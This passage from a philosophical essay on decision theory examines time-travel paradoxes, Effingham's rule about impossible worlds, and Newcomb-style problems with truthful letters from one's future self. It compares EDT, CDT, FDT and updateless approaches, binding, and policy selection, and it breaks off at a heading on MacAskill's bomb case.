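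Bourne and Caddick Bourne explain that whether he would succeed if he tried depends on what you hold fixed. He would succeed if you hold fixed his aim, his gun and his determination, but he would fail if you hold fixed that the grandfather lives. Only the second answer is a good guide to the bet.

Effingham draws a general rule from this. Many philosophers work out what would happen if you did something by considering *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things could have gone. Among the worlds in which you do it, they look at those most like ours. Effingham's rule is that every impossible world is further from ours than every possible one. A world in which a well-kept gun jams at the crucial moment is strange, but it is closer to ours than one in which somebody kills his own grandfather before his parents are born. The rule gives the same answer even if a million time travellers try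 and all have to fail.

The next case applies the rule to something you do yourself. You can trick an enemy into trying to use a time machine. The trick itself is worth −20 to you, his death 1,000, his survival 0, and his successful use of the machine −10,000. The machine works perfectly, so the only thing that could stop him is a virus that has a tiny chance of killing him first, and you can't affect that chance. If you go by the chances, tricking him is worth about −10,000 − 20 = −10,020.

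But Effingham has argued that most kinds of time travel to the past are impossible, and that the few possible kinds would require events so remarkable that the worlds containing them are also very distant. So if you tricked your enemy, the virus would kill him, and the trick is worth 1,000 − 20 = 980. If you didn't trick him, he almost certainly wouldn't catch the virus. Whether he catches it therefore depends on the trick, although no physical process connects them. Effingham calls the physical kind of causation "biff", as when one snooker ball hits another. In his view, dependence without biff is either a kind of causation or a good enough substitute for it in cases like this, so causal decision theorists should take it into account.

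In the war case, if you hold the report fixed, peace without deception is impossible. So if you left the younger Effingham alone, there would be war, and if you deceived him, there would supposedly be peace. CDT and EDT then recommend the same act for different reasons, since EDT doesn't require you to believe that peace depends on the deception. Bourne and Caddick Bourne notice that this resembles Price's view of causation, though Effingham applies the idea only in special cases. With an ordinary predictor, taking both boxes and finding the million is merely unlikely, so the rule about impossible worlds doesn't apply. But Effingham thinks two-boxers should take one box if the predictor is perfect.

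The bet doesn't support a rule this strong. Betting doesn't affect what happens in 1930, so you can hold the grandfather's survival fixed, just as you would the result of a coin toss that you know will land tails. You need Effingham's rule only when your own act makes the impossible outcome look likely, as with the virus, and far fewer people will share his intuition in that case.

Philosophers also disagree about why the traveller fails. Lewis thought some commonplace accident would stop him. *Against the Standard Solution to the Grandfather Paradox* objects that this leaves the failure unexplained, because the traveller *must* fail and nothing is in place to ensure that he does. *Time Travel and the Limits of Logic* (Loewenstein 2026) also rejects Lewis's solution. *Time Travel* (Richmond 2022), an introduction to a collection of papers, describes two newer explanations by Andrew Law and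 Ryan Wasserman. One appeals to the causal fixity of the past, and the other to a principle that no act can succeed if it would undermine itself. Someone could accept either explanation without agreeing that the virus depends on the trick.

Effingham's rule also has alarming consequences. Miller (2021), in *Time Travel*, a review of the book, explains that a single catastrophe is more likely to stop a time traveller than a long series of separate mishaps. Suppose a traveller plans ten attempts on his grandfather's life, each with a 1% chance of failing for its own reason, and has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal heart attack before he starts. The chance of ten separate failures is 1 in 10²⁰, so the heart attack is much more likely to be what stops him. If everyone had a time machine, the most likely obstacle might be something that stopped all of us at once, such as a nuclear war. Effingham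 concludes that we should avoid time travel even if we learn how to do it. According to the University of Birmingham's *Time Travel*, a summary of the book, he also wants us to police particle accelerators in case a particle travels back in time by a few nanoseconds. He accepts these consequences, but others may see them as reasons to reject the rule.

### Cutting off your thumb

Effingham applies the same reasoning to a case from the philosopher Daniel Nolan. You travel back to an archaeological dig where people may keep whatever they unearth, and there is a statue you badly want. You have an aged copy of tomorrow's newspaper, which is probably accurate, and you read in it that a person with one thumb will find the statue. Everyone at the dig appears to have two thumbs. You would rather have the statue than keep both of yours, and you have a pair of hedge clippers. Effingham thinks you should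 cut off one of your thumbs.

The evidential case for doing so is strong. Suppose the newspaper is right, and ten people are digging, each equally likely to find the statue and each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a thumb by accident. If you cut off your thumb, there is a 1/10 chance that you are the one-thumbed finder and a 9/10 × 1/1,000 = 0.0009 chance that someone else is. Given the report, the probability that you find the statue is 0.1/0.1009, or about 99%. If you leave your thumb alone, you are no more likely than anyone else to be the finder, so the probability is 10%.

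Bourne and Caddick Bourne deny that a causal decision theorist has to agree. They say that Effingham has shown at most that impossibility matters to what you should choose, not that time travel does. They also think his argument is incomplete. If you hold the report fixed, you can't find the statue while you have both thumbs, so you wouldn't find it if you kept them. But for the discovery to depend on your act, it must also be true that you *would* find the statue if you cut off your thumb. The impossibility doesn't show this, since somebody else could lose a thumb and find the statue. Having one thumb doesn't help you dig, and removing the other takes time you could spend searching.

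Effingham could fill the gap by also holding fixed that everyone else has two thumbs, so that the finder has to be you. But then the newspaper gives you the same information as if it had named you, and if you had read your own name, cutting off your thumb would seem much less sensible. You could be glad about the statue, sorry about the thumb and curious about how you were going to lose it. Bourne and Caddick Bourne compare this to Macbeth, who considers letting chance make him king without acting himself. They add that Effingham's kind of dependence could run the other way, so that searching hard for the statue brings about the accident to your thumb.

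This second objection relies on intuition, and some people will still be inclined to use the clippers. They might compare the clippers to the soldier's armour, which can be worth buying even if he knows he will survive. But armour protects people, whereas losing a thumb doesn't help anyone find a statue.

Bourne and Caddick Bourne think the same objections apply to the war, though they don't work through the details. Given the report, there will be a war if you leave the younger Effingham alone, but it doesn't follow that there will be peace if you deceive him. You could torture your friend on Monday and still see the missiles launched on Tuesday.

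Holding the report fixed is questionable too. Suppose you torture and poison him to deceive him, and there is no war. Your deception then caused the report, because if you had left him alone, he would never have gone back in time believing in a war, and nobody would have heard of one. Gallow's Causal Independence therefore gives you no reason to hold the report fixed in this history.

An evidential decision theorist can admit this and still go ahead, because the report *has* arrived, and nobody who hears it and does nothing gets peace. The stakes also support Effingham's case. Someone who thinks there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that peace depends on the deception would still expect the deception to save about eight million of the world's eight billion people. A causal decision theorist who rejects this reasoning must either be very confident that Effingham is wrong about dependence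 or believe that torture is wrong even at such odds.

### A predictor with a true record

Bourne and Caddick Bourne also discuss a version of Newcomb's problem that seems to leave no room for two-boxing. The predictor receives an accurate record from the future of how many boxes you took, and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if you took one. In effect, your future self has sent an act report to the predictor instead of to you.

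You know how the arrangement works, so you are certain that the million is there if and only if you take one box. Someone who decides to take both can get the million only by a fluke, such as a last-minute accident that leaves them able to reach out with only one hand. Suppose this happens to 1% of the people who decide to take both boxes. People who decide to take both then get an average of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990, while people who decide on one box get $1,000,000.

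Joyce would not count this as a Newcomb problem, because he requires the chooser to believe that their act won't affect the prediction. William Newcomb, the physicist the problem is named after, doubted that anyone could send such a record, because he thought a device for signalling into the past would allow contradictions.

Even so, Bourne and Caddick Bourne think that a causal decision theorist could reasonably try to take both boxes. If the opaque box is empty, you will at least have $1,000. If it is full, that is only because you will take it alone, so you will get the million and may as well try for the $1,000 too. You know you won't get both, but you will have lost the $1,000 by accident instead of giving it up on purpose. They don't think CDT requires this, since a causal decision theorist could also reason that taking both boxes would cause the opaque one to be empty, and so take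 only the opaque box.

The case for one-boxing is much stronger than the case for two-boxing. Here your choice affects what is in the opaque box, through a causal chain with one link that runs backwards in time. A person who assumes the million will be there whatever they try makes the same mistake as someone who takes $1 instead of $100 because they have heard they will soon be $100 richer. Bourne and Caddick Bourne accept that stricter conditions could leave nobody with a reason to take both boxes, but the conditions they describe already seem strict enough to do that.

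### Absurd or irrational?

Bourne and Caddick Bourne defend two-boxing here because they think, more generally, that a rational choice can look absurd. Suppose you aren't superstitious, and you walk under a ladder despite a superstitious friend's warning. You immediately trip, your keys fall down a drain and a car squashes your hat. You made no mistake, but you look ridiculous, partly because of your friend's beliefs. Both sides in Newcomb's problem are in this position. The two-boxer seems to have been too stubborn to become a millionaire, and the one-boxer seems to have given up $1,000 for no reason.

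Bourne and Caddick Bourne extend this to people who ignore foreknowledge altogether. Price calls someone who still bets on heads after hearing Satan's tip a "mad-dog objectivist". They think this position is viable but embarrassing. In their view, someone who can't bear the embarrassment may bet on tails without being inconsistent or converting to another theory. They think the bet may only show that being rational is sometimes too absurd to put up with.

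This is a good account of the original Newcomb's problem, but it works less well for the mad-dog objectivist. Your fall after walking under the ladder was a coincidence that your beliefs gave you no reason to expect, whereas the objectivist expects to lose, on evidence they accept. If their bet is absurd but not irrational, the same could be true of a bet on killing the grandfather, and it becomes hard to say what an irrational bet would be. Bourne and Caddick Bourne could reply that a standard of rationality must at least work well in other situations, as matching your confidence to the chances usually does. But working well elsewhere is a poor reason to apply a standard where you know it will fail.

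Their view also doesn't much help someone decide whether to torture the younger Effingham. Either choice may look absurd to people who would have made the other, but torturing him may be for nothing, and refusing may let everyone die.

### Should you believe the traveller?

So far, we have assumed that the dying man really came from the future. If someone like him turned up at your door, fraud or delusion would be a far better explanation than time travel. In 2000 and 2001, somebody calling himself John Titor wrote on internet forums that he was a soldier from 2036. He predicted a civil war in the United States within a few years and a nuclear war in 2015, and neither happened. But he had also said that his own history might differ slightly from that of his readers, so believers could blame any failed prediction on the difference. This made his warnings useless even if he was sincere.

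Suppose you think there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a time traveller will visit you, and a one-in-a-million chance that somebody will attempt an equally convincing hoax. When a convincing visitor arrives, a hoax is a thousand times more likely. His knowing your secrets is weak evidence against a hoax, because a careful hoaxer would have found them out. It would be stronger evidence if he gave you the winning numbers for next week's lottery. If there are 14 million possible combinations and his numbers come up, the odds shift by a factor of 14 million, and he is now 14,000 times more likely to be genuine than to be a hoaxer who guessed. You would still have to consider whether he had rigged the draw.

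Effingham's plan illustrates how even a genuine traveller may be wrong about the war. A sincere report of disaster is weaker evidence when people are more willing to deceive travellers before sending them back.

Price (2026), in *Lewis and the Price of Time Travel*, withdraws one argument for a low initial estimate, that time travel is improbable because it would require so many coincidences. He once endorsed this argument but now accepts that it begs the question. The philosopher Jenann Ismael imagines rockets designed to send a probe back in time to prevent their own launch. If such rockets existed, something would go wrong every time, even over hundreds of millions of attempts. This would not be improbable, because no other result is possible.

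But Price points out that a similar defence could protect almost any theory. Galileo argued that if heavier stones fall faster, then tying a light stone to a heavy one should make the pair fall both faster and slower than the heavy stone alone. A follower of Aristotle could reply that some accident will always spoil the experiment. That reply is consistent, but nobody has to find it plausible. Price thinks it reasonable to treat time travel as highly implausible too. It would allow signals faster than light, which many physicists are very reluctant to accept, and he knows of no strong argument that it actually occurs. An initial estimate of one in a billion may therefore be too high.

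Effingham's own position makes the traveller even harder to believe. He holds that impossible events can have a positive chance of happening but that you should give them zero credence, and he concludes that on a single timeline you should never expect time travel to happen. Under the usual rule for updating, no evidence can raise a credence of exactly zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Effingham does allow that a few kinds of journey are possible, so the traveller in his story could be genuine, but you would need extraordinary evidence to believe it.

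He is more open to time travel in worlds with extra universes or an extra dimension of time, where travellers can change the past and we might expect some to arrive. But in those worlds, a traveller's report of war would not mean that war had to come. You could try to prevent it by ordinary means, so nobody would need to torture anyone.

To carry out Effingham's plan on a single timeline, you also need a time machine. A working one would be better evidence than anything the traveller could tell you. But if he is a hoaxer, you have no reason to think that anyone has ever travelled in time. On Effingham's view, the better your machine looks, the more likely some calamity is to stop you from using it, so torturing the younger Effingham and strapping him into the machine might make a nuclear war more likely.

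## When does a policy of ignoring the future self pay?

Suppose the letter from next Tuesday truthfully reports what is in the opaque box, and the predictor knew you would receive it. You then know what the box contains before you choose, so this is the same problem that philosophers usually describe with two transparent boxes. Gibbard and Harper discussed such a case in the 1970s. Yudkowsky and Soares use a later version from Gary Drescher, in which the predictor considers only what you would do if you found both boxes full. In the letter version, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if they expect you to take only that box after reading "full", and otherwise leaves it empty.

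Followers of EDT and CDT take both boxes whichever word they read. As *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out, once you know what is in a box, your choice is no longer evidence about its contents, even under EDT.

A follower of FDT who reads "full" takes only the opaque box and leaves behind $1,000 that is certainly there. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that most people think this is a mistake. But Schwarz reports in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that many undergraduates who favoured one-boxing in the ordinary problem agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also applied to transparent boxes.

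### Four ways of responding to the letter

To see what FDT has in its favour, compare whole policies instead of single choices. Let q be how likely you are to take both boxes if you read "empty". If you would take one box on reading "full", the predictor foresees this 99% of the time and you get the million. The other 1% of the time, you read "empty" and get $1,000 if you take both. On average, you get

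0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q

If you would take both boxes on reading "full", the predictor fills the opaque box only by mistake, and you get

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

Setting q to 0 or 1 gives the value of each policy:

| On reading "full" | On reading "empty" | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take one box | $990,000 |
| Take one box | Take both | $990,010 |
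| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one box | $10,010 |

If ignoring your future self means doing the same thing whatever the letter contains, you could always take only the opaque box or always take both. The first policy earns $979,000 more on average, so "ignore the letter" is too vague to be useful advice. The best policy uses the letter: you take only the opaque box unless the letter reports that it is empty, in which case you also take the $1,000. This earns $10 more on average than always taking only the opaque box, because the predictor occasionally leaves that box empty by mistake. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), which compares the theories in simulated populations, finds that followers of FDT do better with transparent boxes than with an opaque one for the same reason.

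Taking one box on "full" and both on "empty" beats always taking both whenever the predictor's accuracy is above about 50.03%, which is barely better than chance.

FDT reaches this result because its followers use the letter to work out which output of their procedure they are choosing, namely the output for someone who has read "full". If that output were "take both", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it, and they would almost certainly be reading "empty" instead. They don't need to know q, because taking one box on "full" is better whatever q is. Followers of EDT or CDT, by contrast, stop considering the possibility that the box is empty once they read "full".

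Schwarz objects that this changes the subject. Under FDT, you should consider what would happen if the theory's correct recommendation were different, not what would happen if you acted differently. When you can see the million, taking both boxes would get you the million and the thousand.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a case adapted from Derek Parfit. You are dying in the desert, which is as bad for you as losing $1,000,000. A driver will take you to the city only if she believes you will pay her $1,000 from a cash machine there, and she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. She can't make you pay once you arrive. Arriving safely is like reading "full", since you already have the large benefit and the only question is whether to give up $1,000. Followers of EDT and CDT would keep the money. If they know this about themselves, they can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver usually leaves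 them behind.

Many people think you should pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that these people are responding to how vividly each story describes the loss, or to the wrong of betraying someone who saved your life, and conclude that we shouldn't trust these intuitions much. But the moral difference might be a good reason to treat the cases differently. You owe the driver your life and promised to pay her, but you owe the predictor nothing. To test the claim about money alone, we would have to imagine a driver you don't mind cheating, and I suspect fewer people would then insist on paying.

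Pruss (2025), in *An instability in Newcomb one-boxing*, argues that one-boxers should take both boxes even without a letter. If you know you have the character of a one-boxer, you can infer that the predictor expected you to take one box and that the million is there. Pruss thinks it is then obvious that you should take both. You can predict that you won't, but people often predict that they will fail to do the rational thing.

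If the predictor went only by your character, a follower of EDT has to agree with Pruss, because once you know your character, your choice gives no further evidence about the box. A follower of FDT doesn't have to agree. They may be 99% sure that the box is full, but only because their procedure outputs "one box", so they don't hold the full box fixed when they imagine taking both. Whether you infer the contents of the box from your character or learn them from next Tuesday's letter, you face the same question of whether to hold them fixed once you know them.

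### How much depends on the predictor's rule

The extra $10 for heeding "empty" depends on Drescher's predictor ignoring what you would do with an empty box. In Gibbard and Harper's version, the predictor instead forecasts what you will actually do. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, points out that some ways of responding then let the predictor choose your act. If you would take one box on seeing the million and both on seeing an empty box, the predictor will be right whether it fills the box or leaves it empty. Meacham assumes that a predictor in this position is stingy and leaves the box empty, so you get the million only if you would take one box whatever you saw.

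The next table gives each policy's average winnings under four other possible rules, with a predictor who is 99% accurate about the behavior each rule depends on. The predictor fills the box only if they expect you to do what the column describes.

| Your policy | One box on "full" | One box on "empty" | One box on either letter | Both boxes on "full" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | **$990,000** | $10,000 |
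| One on "full", both on "empty" | **$990,010** | $10,990 | $10,990 | $10,990 |
| Always take both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 | **$991,000** |
| Both on "full", one on "empty" | $10,010 | **$990,990** | $10,010 | $990,990 |

Each policy is best under one of the rules. Ignoring the letter and always taking one box is best only when the predictor rewards people who would do that. If the predictor fills the box based on what you would do if it were empty, you should be willing to turn down the $1,000 and get nothing, because people with that policy hardly ever find the box empty. The same policy does worst under Drescher's rule.

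The last column is similar to a case that Schwarz calls Newcomb's Revenge. A demon works out what you would do in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, and then offers you a different pair of boxes. If you would have taken one box in the ordinary problem, the demon leaves the opaque box empty. If you would have taken both, she puts $1 million in it. Everyone should take both boxes from the demon, including followers of FDT, but people disposed to one-box in the ordinary problem will get only $1,000.

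Schwarz uses this against the claim that one-boxers generally do better. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we would all be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, since its followers get more of what they want. If she is as likely to meet the demon as to meet the predictor, we have no reason to be glad. Followers of FDT may call the demon unfair, but Schwarz sees no relevant difference between rewarding people for being disposed to take one box and rewarding them for being disposed to take two.

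A commenter on Schwarz's post answered that the two are not equally likely. People often decide how much to trust each other by judging whether the other person would cheat if given the chance, and they seldom punish someone for being trustworthy. Schwarz replied that real people also care about integrity, reputation and each other, so they may have reasons to cooperate that don't depend on any special decision theory. The commenter's point still seems right, though limited. Which policy works better is partly an empirical question about the predictors you are likely to meet, and if most of them reward restraint, a habit of restraint will be beneficial. But it would be a mistake to apply that habit to a letter without asking what this predictor was looking for.

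### Paying not to know

A follower of EDT who expects the letter knows that they will take both boxes whatever it says, so they expect to get $11,000. If they could avoid reading it, they would take one box and expect $990,000. They should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,000 to have someone destroy the letter unopened.

This assumes that the predictor also foresaw whether you would read the letter, and based the forecast on what you would then do. If the predictor considered only how you would respond to the word "full", burning the letter wouldn't be a sign that the box is full, and you would have no reason to pay.

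*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) presents this as a two-step problem called Newcomb with Looking. You first choose whether to look into the opaque box, and then whether to take one box or both. Looking is free and doesn't change what is in the box.

Economists usually assume that a rational person never expects to be worse off for receiving free information, because they can always disregard it. Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming that a follower of EDT can't do this. The follower wants the same thing before and after reading the letter, and knows strictly more afterward, yet would pay a fortune beforehand to stay ignorant. Mary, in Arntzenius's example, already knew that she would wish for a different choice once she had seen the boxes. Here, someone with the same kind of foresight would pay to prevent that change of mind.

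A defender of EDT could reply that sensible people sometimes avoid information. A hostage, for example, may be safer not seeing the kidnapper's face. But the kidnapper reacts to what the hostage knows, and the hostage may have no way to make that knowledge harmless, whereas the predictor reacts to what you would do after reading the letter. If you would still take one box after reading "full", the letter would do you no harm, so it is natural to blame your response instead of the letter. A causal decision theorist would object that the follower of EDT would pay to burn the letter even after the box's contents are fixed, when burning it can't add any money.

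Followers of CDT don't mind reading the letter, because they take both boxes and expect $11,000 whether or not they read it. A follower of FDT under Drescher's rule would pay up to $10 to read it.

A follower of EDT might try to make the letter harmless by arranging a penalty. In *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the chooser can put $1,001 in escrow before looking, and gets it back only by taking one box. Someone who then finds both boxes full would gain $1,000 by taking both but lose the $1,001, so they take one. The post reports a failed attempt to derive the expected result, that EDT recommends the deposit, from a model with two steps. EDT does recommend it if the predictor bases the forecast partly on whether you will make the deposit. Making the deposit is then a sign of a full box and is worth $990,000, compared with $11,000 for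 not making it. The deposit is still worth $10 less than the best policy under Drescher's rule, because the penalty also stops you from taking the $1,000 when the opaque box is empty. You could fix that by forfeiting the deposit only if you take both boxes after reading "full".

### A bet that nobody predicts

Now go back to the fair coin, with a bet that gains you $100 on heads and loses you $50 on tails. Your future self will truthfully report how the coin lands before you decide. Nobody has predicted your response, and the bet has no effect on the coin. The four policies are worth the following amounts:

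| On reading "heads" | On reading "tails" | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Bet | Bet | $25 |
| Bet | Don't bet | $50 |
| Don't bet | Don't bet | $0 |
| Don't bet | Bet | −$25 |

If you ignore the letter, the best you can do is bet every time and make $25. If you heed it, you make $50, so you should be willing to pay up to $25 to receive it.

In this case, you can find the best policy by choosing the best response to each letter separately. This works because the coin lands heads half the time whatever your policy is, so changing how you would respond to "tails" affects only what happens when the coin lands tails. In the transparent problem, changing how you would respond to "full" also changes how often you read "full", so choosing the best response to each letter can leave you with a bad policy overall.

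Heeding a true report can lower your average winnings only if someone's earlier act depended on how you would respond. In that case, you need to know their rule to work out whether it will.

You can turn the coin bet into the other kind of case by adding a cautious bookmaker. Suppose the bet is a promotion, and the bookmaker can afford to lose an average of $25 a customer but not $50. The bookmaker therefore offers it only to people they expect to bet regardless of what is in the letter, and predicts this correctly 99% of the time. Someone who always bets now makes 0.99 × $25 = $24.75 on average. Someone who heeds the letter makes 0.01 × $50 = 50 cents, because they get the offer only 1% of the time. It now pays to ignore your future self, even though the coin, the letter and the payoffs are the same as before.

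The earlier act can also be sending the letter. Meacham discusses a case from Arntzenius in which you bet on ten baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game. You win $1 or lose $2 if you bet on the Yankees, and win $2 or lose $1 if you bet on the Red Sox. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it. We can replace the predictor with a letter from your future self that reads "I won" or "I lost" without naming a team.

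A follower of EDT bets on the Red Sox every time. If the letter reads "I won", winning $2 is better than winning $1, and if it reads "I lost", losing $1 is better than losing $2. Over ten bets, they can expect to win once and lose nine times, for a net loss of $7. Someone who ignores the letters and always bets on the Yankees can expect to gain $7.

Your policy affects which letters you receive, even though no predictor has arranged the games to punish anyone. If you always bet on the Red Sox, most of your letters will read "I lost". You can't do better by varying your bets with the letter. Suppose you bet on the Yankees when you read "I won" and on the Red Sox when you read "I lost". Whenever the Red Sox are going to win, neither letter could be true, just as no letter could be true if you always did the opposite of what it reports. The reverse plan fails in the same way whenever the Yankees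 are going to win. Only the two plans that ignore the letter allow it to be true whichever team wins, and always betting on the Yankees is the better of the two.

Meacham takes this as a case in which followers of CDT do better than followers of EDT, because the letter contains nothing causally relevant to the game. But that holds only for followers of the version of CDT that uses only chances, who also bet on heads after reading "tails". With Gallow's repairs, someone who was about to back the Yankees and then reads "I lost" should conclude that the Red Sox will win and prefer to back them. Once they expect to back the Red Sox, they should conclude that the Yankees will win. So a causal decision theorist can't easily get both the $50 from the coin and the $7 from the baseball, unless they choose a policy before any letters arrive.

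### Choosing the policy first

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call a theory *updateless* if its followers choose a policy before taking account of what they observe, then do what it prescribes for that observation. The idea comes from Wei Dai's updateless decision theory of 2009. Despite the name, an updateless chooser still uses evidence. In the coin bet, the best policy is to bet after reading "heads" but not after reading "tails", so an updateless chooser does that. Soares and Fallenstein point out that responding to each observation as it comes is usually the best policy, but someone who compares all the policies can reject it when another is better.

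Their main example is a kind of blackmail. A researcher can predict how an automated stock trader will behave, and has written a virus that would cost both of them at least $150 million. Once the virus is released, the trader can stop it only by paying the researcher $100 million within 24 hours. The researcher hates risk and will release the virus only if quite sure that the trader will pay. On CDT, the trader should pay after reading that the virus is out, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the trader's policy is to refuse, the researcher has no reason to release it, so the only traders who receive a true message that the virus is out are those who would pay.

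Choosing a policy is not enough if you still evaluate policies by their causal effects. In a variation, the researcher makes the forecast from an old copy of the trader's program, and the trader can later change its own program so that it would refuse. Nothing the trader does now can affect what the old copy would do, so by causal reasoning it gains nothing by becoming a refuser. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that a trader following CDT might even pay $49 million to avoid being changed. They conclude that the trader must also reason, as in FDT, that the old copy and the current program will reach the same decision.

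The same point applies to the boxes. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) defines the *ex ante optimal policy* as the one you would have wanted to commit to at some earlier time, before you faced the decision. For a causal decision theorist, which policy that is depends on the earlier time you choose. If the predictor based the forecast on your DNA at birth, committing to one box at any time in your life would have had no effect on it. An evidential decision theorist can evaluate the policy from any point before the letter arrives, since being a one-boxer is good news whether or not the forecast has already been made.

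Cooper and colleagues also ask whether a causal decision theorist could reach the best policy without commitments by supposing, like Neal, that they might be the predictor's simulation. They prove that this can work under certain conditions, including that small changes in your policy never cause sudden jumps in the predictor's behavior. But if you might be the simulation, you can't be certain that the letter is true. To find out how you would respond to "full", the predictor has to show the simulated you a letter that reads "full", whatever ends up in the box.

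It is harder to decide how much an updateless chooser should disregard. Suppose somebody flips a fair coin. If it lands tails, they ask you for $100. If it lands heads, they pay you $10,000, but only if they predicted that you would have paid on tails. Before the flip, a policy of paying has an expected value of half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950. Once you know the coin has landed tails, paying just loses you $100, but an updateless chooser pays anyway. This case, known as *counterfactual mugging*, differs from the simple coin bet only in that the other person's behaviour depends on how you would respond to bad news.

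*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Abram Demski, 2017) discusses a version in which the "coin" is a mathematical fact you could work out with enough thought. Demski proposes thinking for a short time, using the beliefs you have at that point to choose a policy, and letting that policy determine how you use whatever you work out later. If you choose too late, you will already know how the coin landed and will refuse to pay. If you choose too early, your beliefs will be too crude to pick a sensible policy. Demski calls the method "a dirty trick" and has no principled way to find the right moment.

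In a comment on the post, Stuart Armstrong suggested committing in advance to disregard how the coin lands, which is close to a policy of ignoring the future. Demski agreed that this works for the mugging but doubted that information always divides neatly into things to ignore and things to learn from. It is better to ask how you want your actions to respond to a piece of information, and ignoring it is one possible answer. Drescher's version of the boxes supports Demski, because committing to disregard the letter is worth $990,000, while the best policy takes account of "empty" and is worth $10 more.

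Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, defends a causal theory whose followers choose policies and decline to condition on what they observe at certain times. Barnett admits that this looks odd but argues that it becomes a virtue when you need to give reliable assurances. For example, a driver has reason to trust a hitchhiker's promise to pay on arrival only if arriving won't change the hitchhiker's mind.

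### Binding yourself

You can get many of the same benefits without a new decision theory if you can make your later choice impossible to change. In 2004, Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne called this *binding* and showed that it can help even when nobody is predicting you. In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster so that she has seen them all within two minutes. She values each piece by its fraction of the apple, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Whatever she does about the others, accepting any one piece makes her slightly better off and can't change whether she accepts infinitely many. So she accepts them all and ends up 9 worse off than if she had refused them all. If she could bind herself at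 the start to stop after the first hundred pieces, she would have nearly all of the apple and stay in Eden.

Meacham distinguishes binding yourself from having willpower. Someone who can bind themselves has an extra option now, which leads directly to the result of a whole plan. Extra willpower wouldn't help a follower of EDT or CDT in these cases, because a strong-willed follower would carry out the plan their theory recommends at each step.

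Followers of EDT and CDT would both bind themselves in the transparent-box case, but by different deadlines. As in the ordinary problem, a follower of CDT sees no benefit in binding themselves after the forecast, but before it they would pay up to $979,010 to be bound to the best policy under Drescher's rule. A follower of EDT can bind themselves at any time before reading the letter, provided that the predictor could foresee it. Binding also helps followers of EDT in the baseball case, where they would commit to betting on the Yankees before the first letter arrived. Meacham adds that a follower of EDT who had somehow known since birth what the box held would take both boxes, even if they could bind themselves.

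Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne concluded that disasters like Eve's don't count against standard decision theory. People who can't bind themselves are just unlucky, and certain situations exploit them. Meacham thinks this is a poor defence. If someone complains that a theory leads Eve to disaster, it is no answer that she would have been fine in a different situation with more options. The defence would be reasonable if *no* theory could help a person who can't bind themselves, but Meacham describes one that can. Let s be a complete strategy, which specifies an act for every decision problem you might face, and let P₀ be your initial probabilities, before you learned anything. The *cohesive expected utility* of s is

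C(s) = Σ P₀(w | s) × D(w)

You then do whatever the best strategy prescribes for the problem in front of you. For the letter under Drescher's rule, the winnings are the same as in the table of four policies, so you take one box if you read "full" and both if you read "empty". You act as you would have bound yourself to act if given the chance, but you need no willpower, plans or earlier promise to do so.

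Meacham's theory has the same difficulty with timing as Demski's. Your first actual beliefs, perhaps as a small child, seem an arbitrary basis for deciding what to do about boxes today. Meacham prefers to use the probabilities you ought to have if you had no evidence, but philosophers disagree about whether there is a single correct set of these. The choice of starting probabilities may not matter much for the letter, since almost any reasonable set from before the forecast gives the same answer, but it would matter if you had to decide how likely you were to meet Schwarz's demon.

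Schwarz is sympathetic to the view that ideally rational people could bind themselves, but denies that this makes one-boxing a rational choice. On this view, someone who has bound themselves to take one box makes no decision when the time comes, and carries out the plan like an automaton. A rational person may therefore end up taking one box, though nobody can rationally decide to take it. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, an online essay, similarly suggests that theories like FDT are about which commitments to make, and so don't compete with CDT or EDT over what to do when you haven't made one. Everyone agrees, for example, that you should commit to refusing blackmail before the blackmailer makes any forecast, if you can.

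Yudkowsky and Soares reject this division of labour because commitments take foresight and often cost money, and you may not know in advance that you will face a predictor. They also think that if it is rational to commit to something, it should be rational to behave predictably as though you had. Some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, reply that a rational person's later choices can differ from their plans. People who never had the chance to commit still face the original choice. They have read "full" and believe it, and the only thing stopping them from taking another $1,000 is a policy they never formally adopted.

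## Is it rational to ignore a message you know to be true?

Walking away from $1,000 in a transparent box looks odd, but you still go home with a million. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, describes a case in which carrying out the policy kills you. You are the last person in the universe, and you must take one of two open boxes. The left box is free and the right one costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to find out which you would take. If the simulation took the right box, she put a bomb in the left one, and anyone who takes that box will burn slowly to death. If the simulation took the left box, she put nothing in it. She errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she expected you to take the right box, so she put a bomb in the left one. You have a happy life, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

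Followers of CDT and EDT pay the $100. Followers of FDT take the left box, knowing what is in it.

### Why FDT recommends the left box

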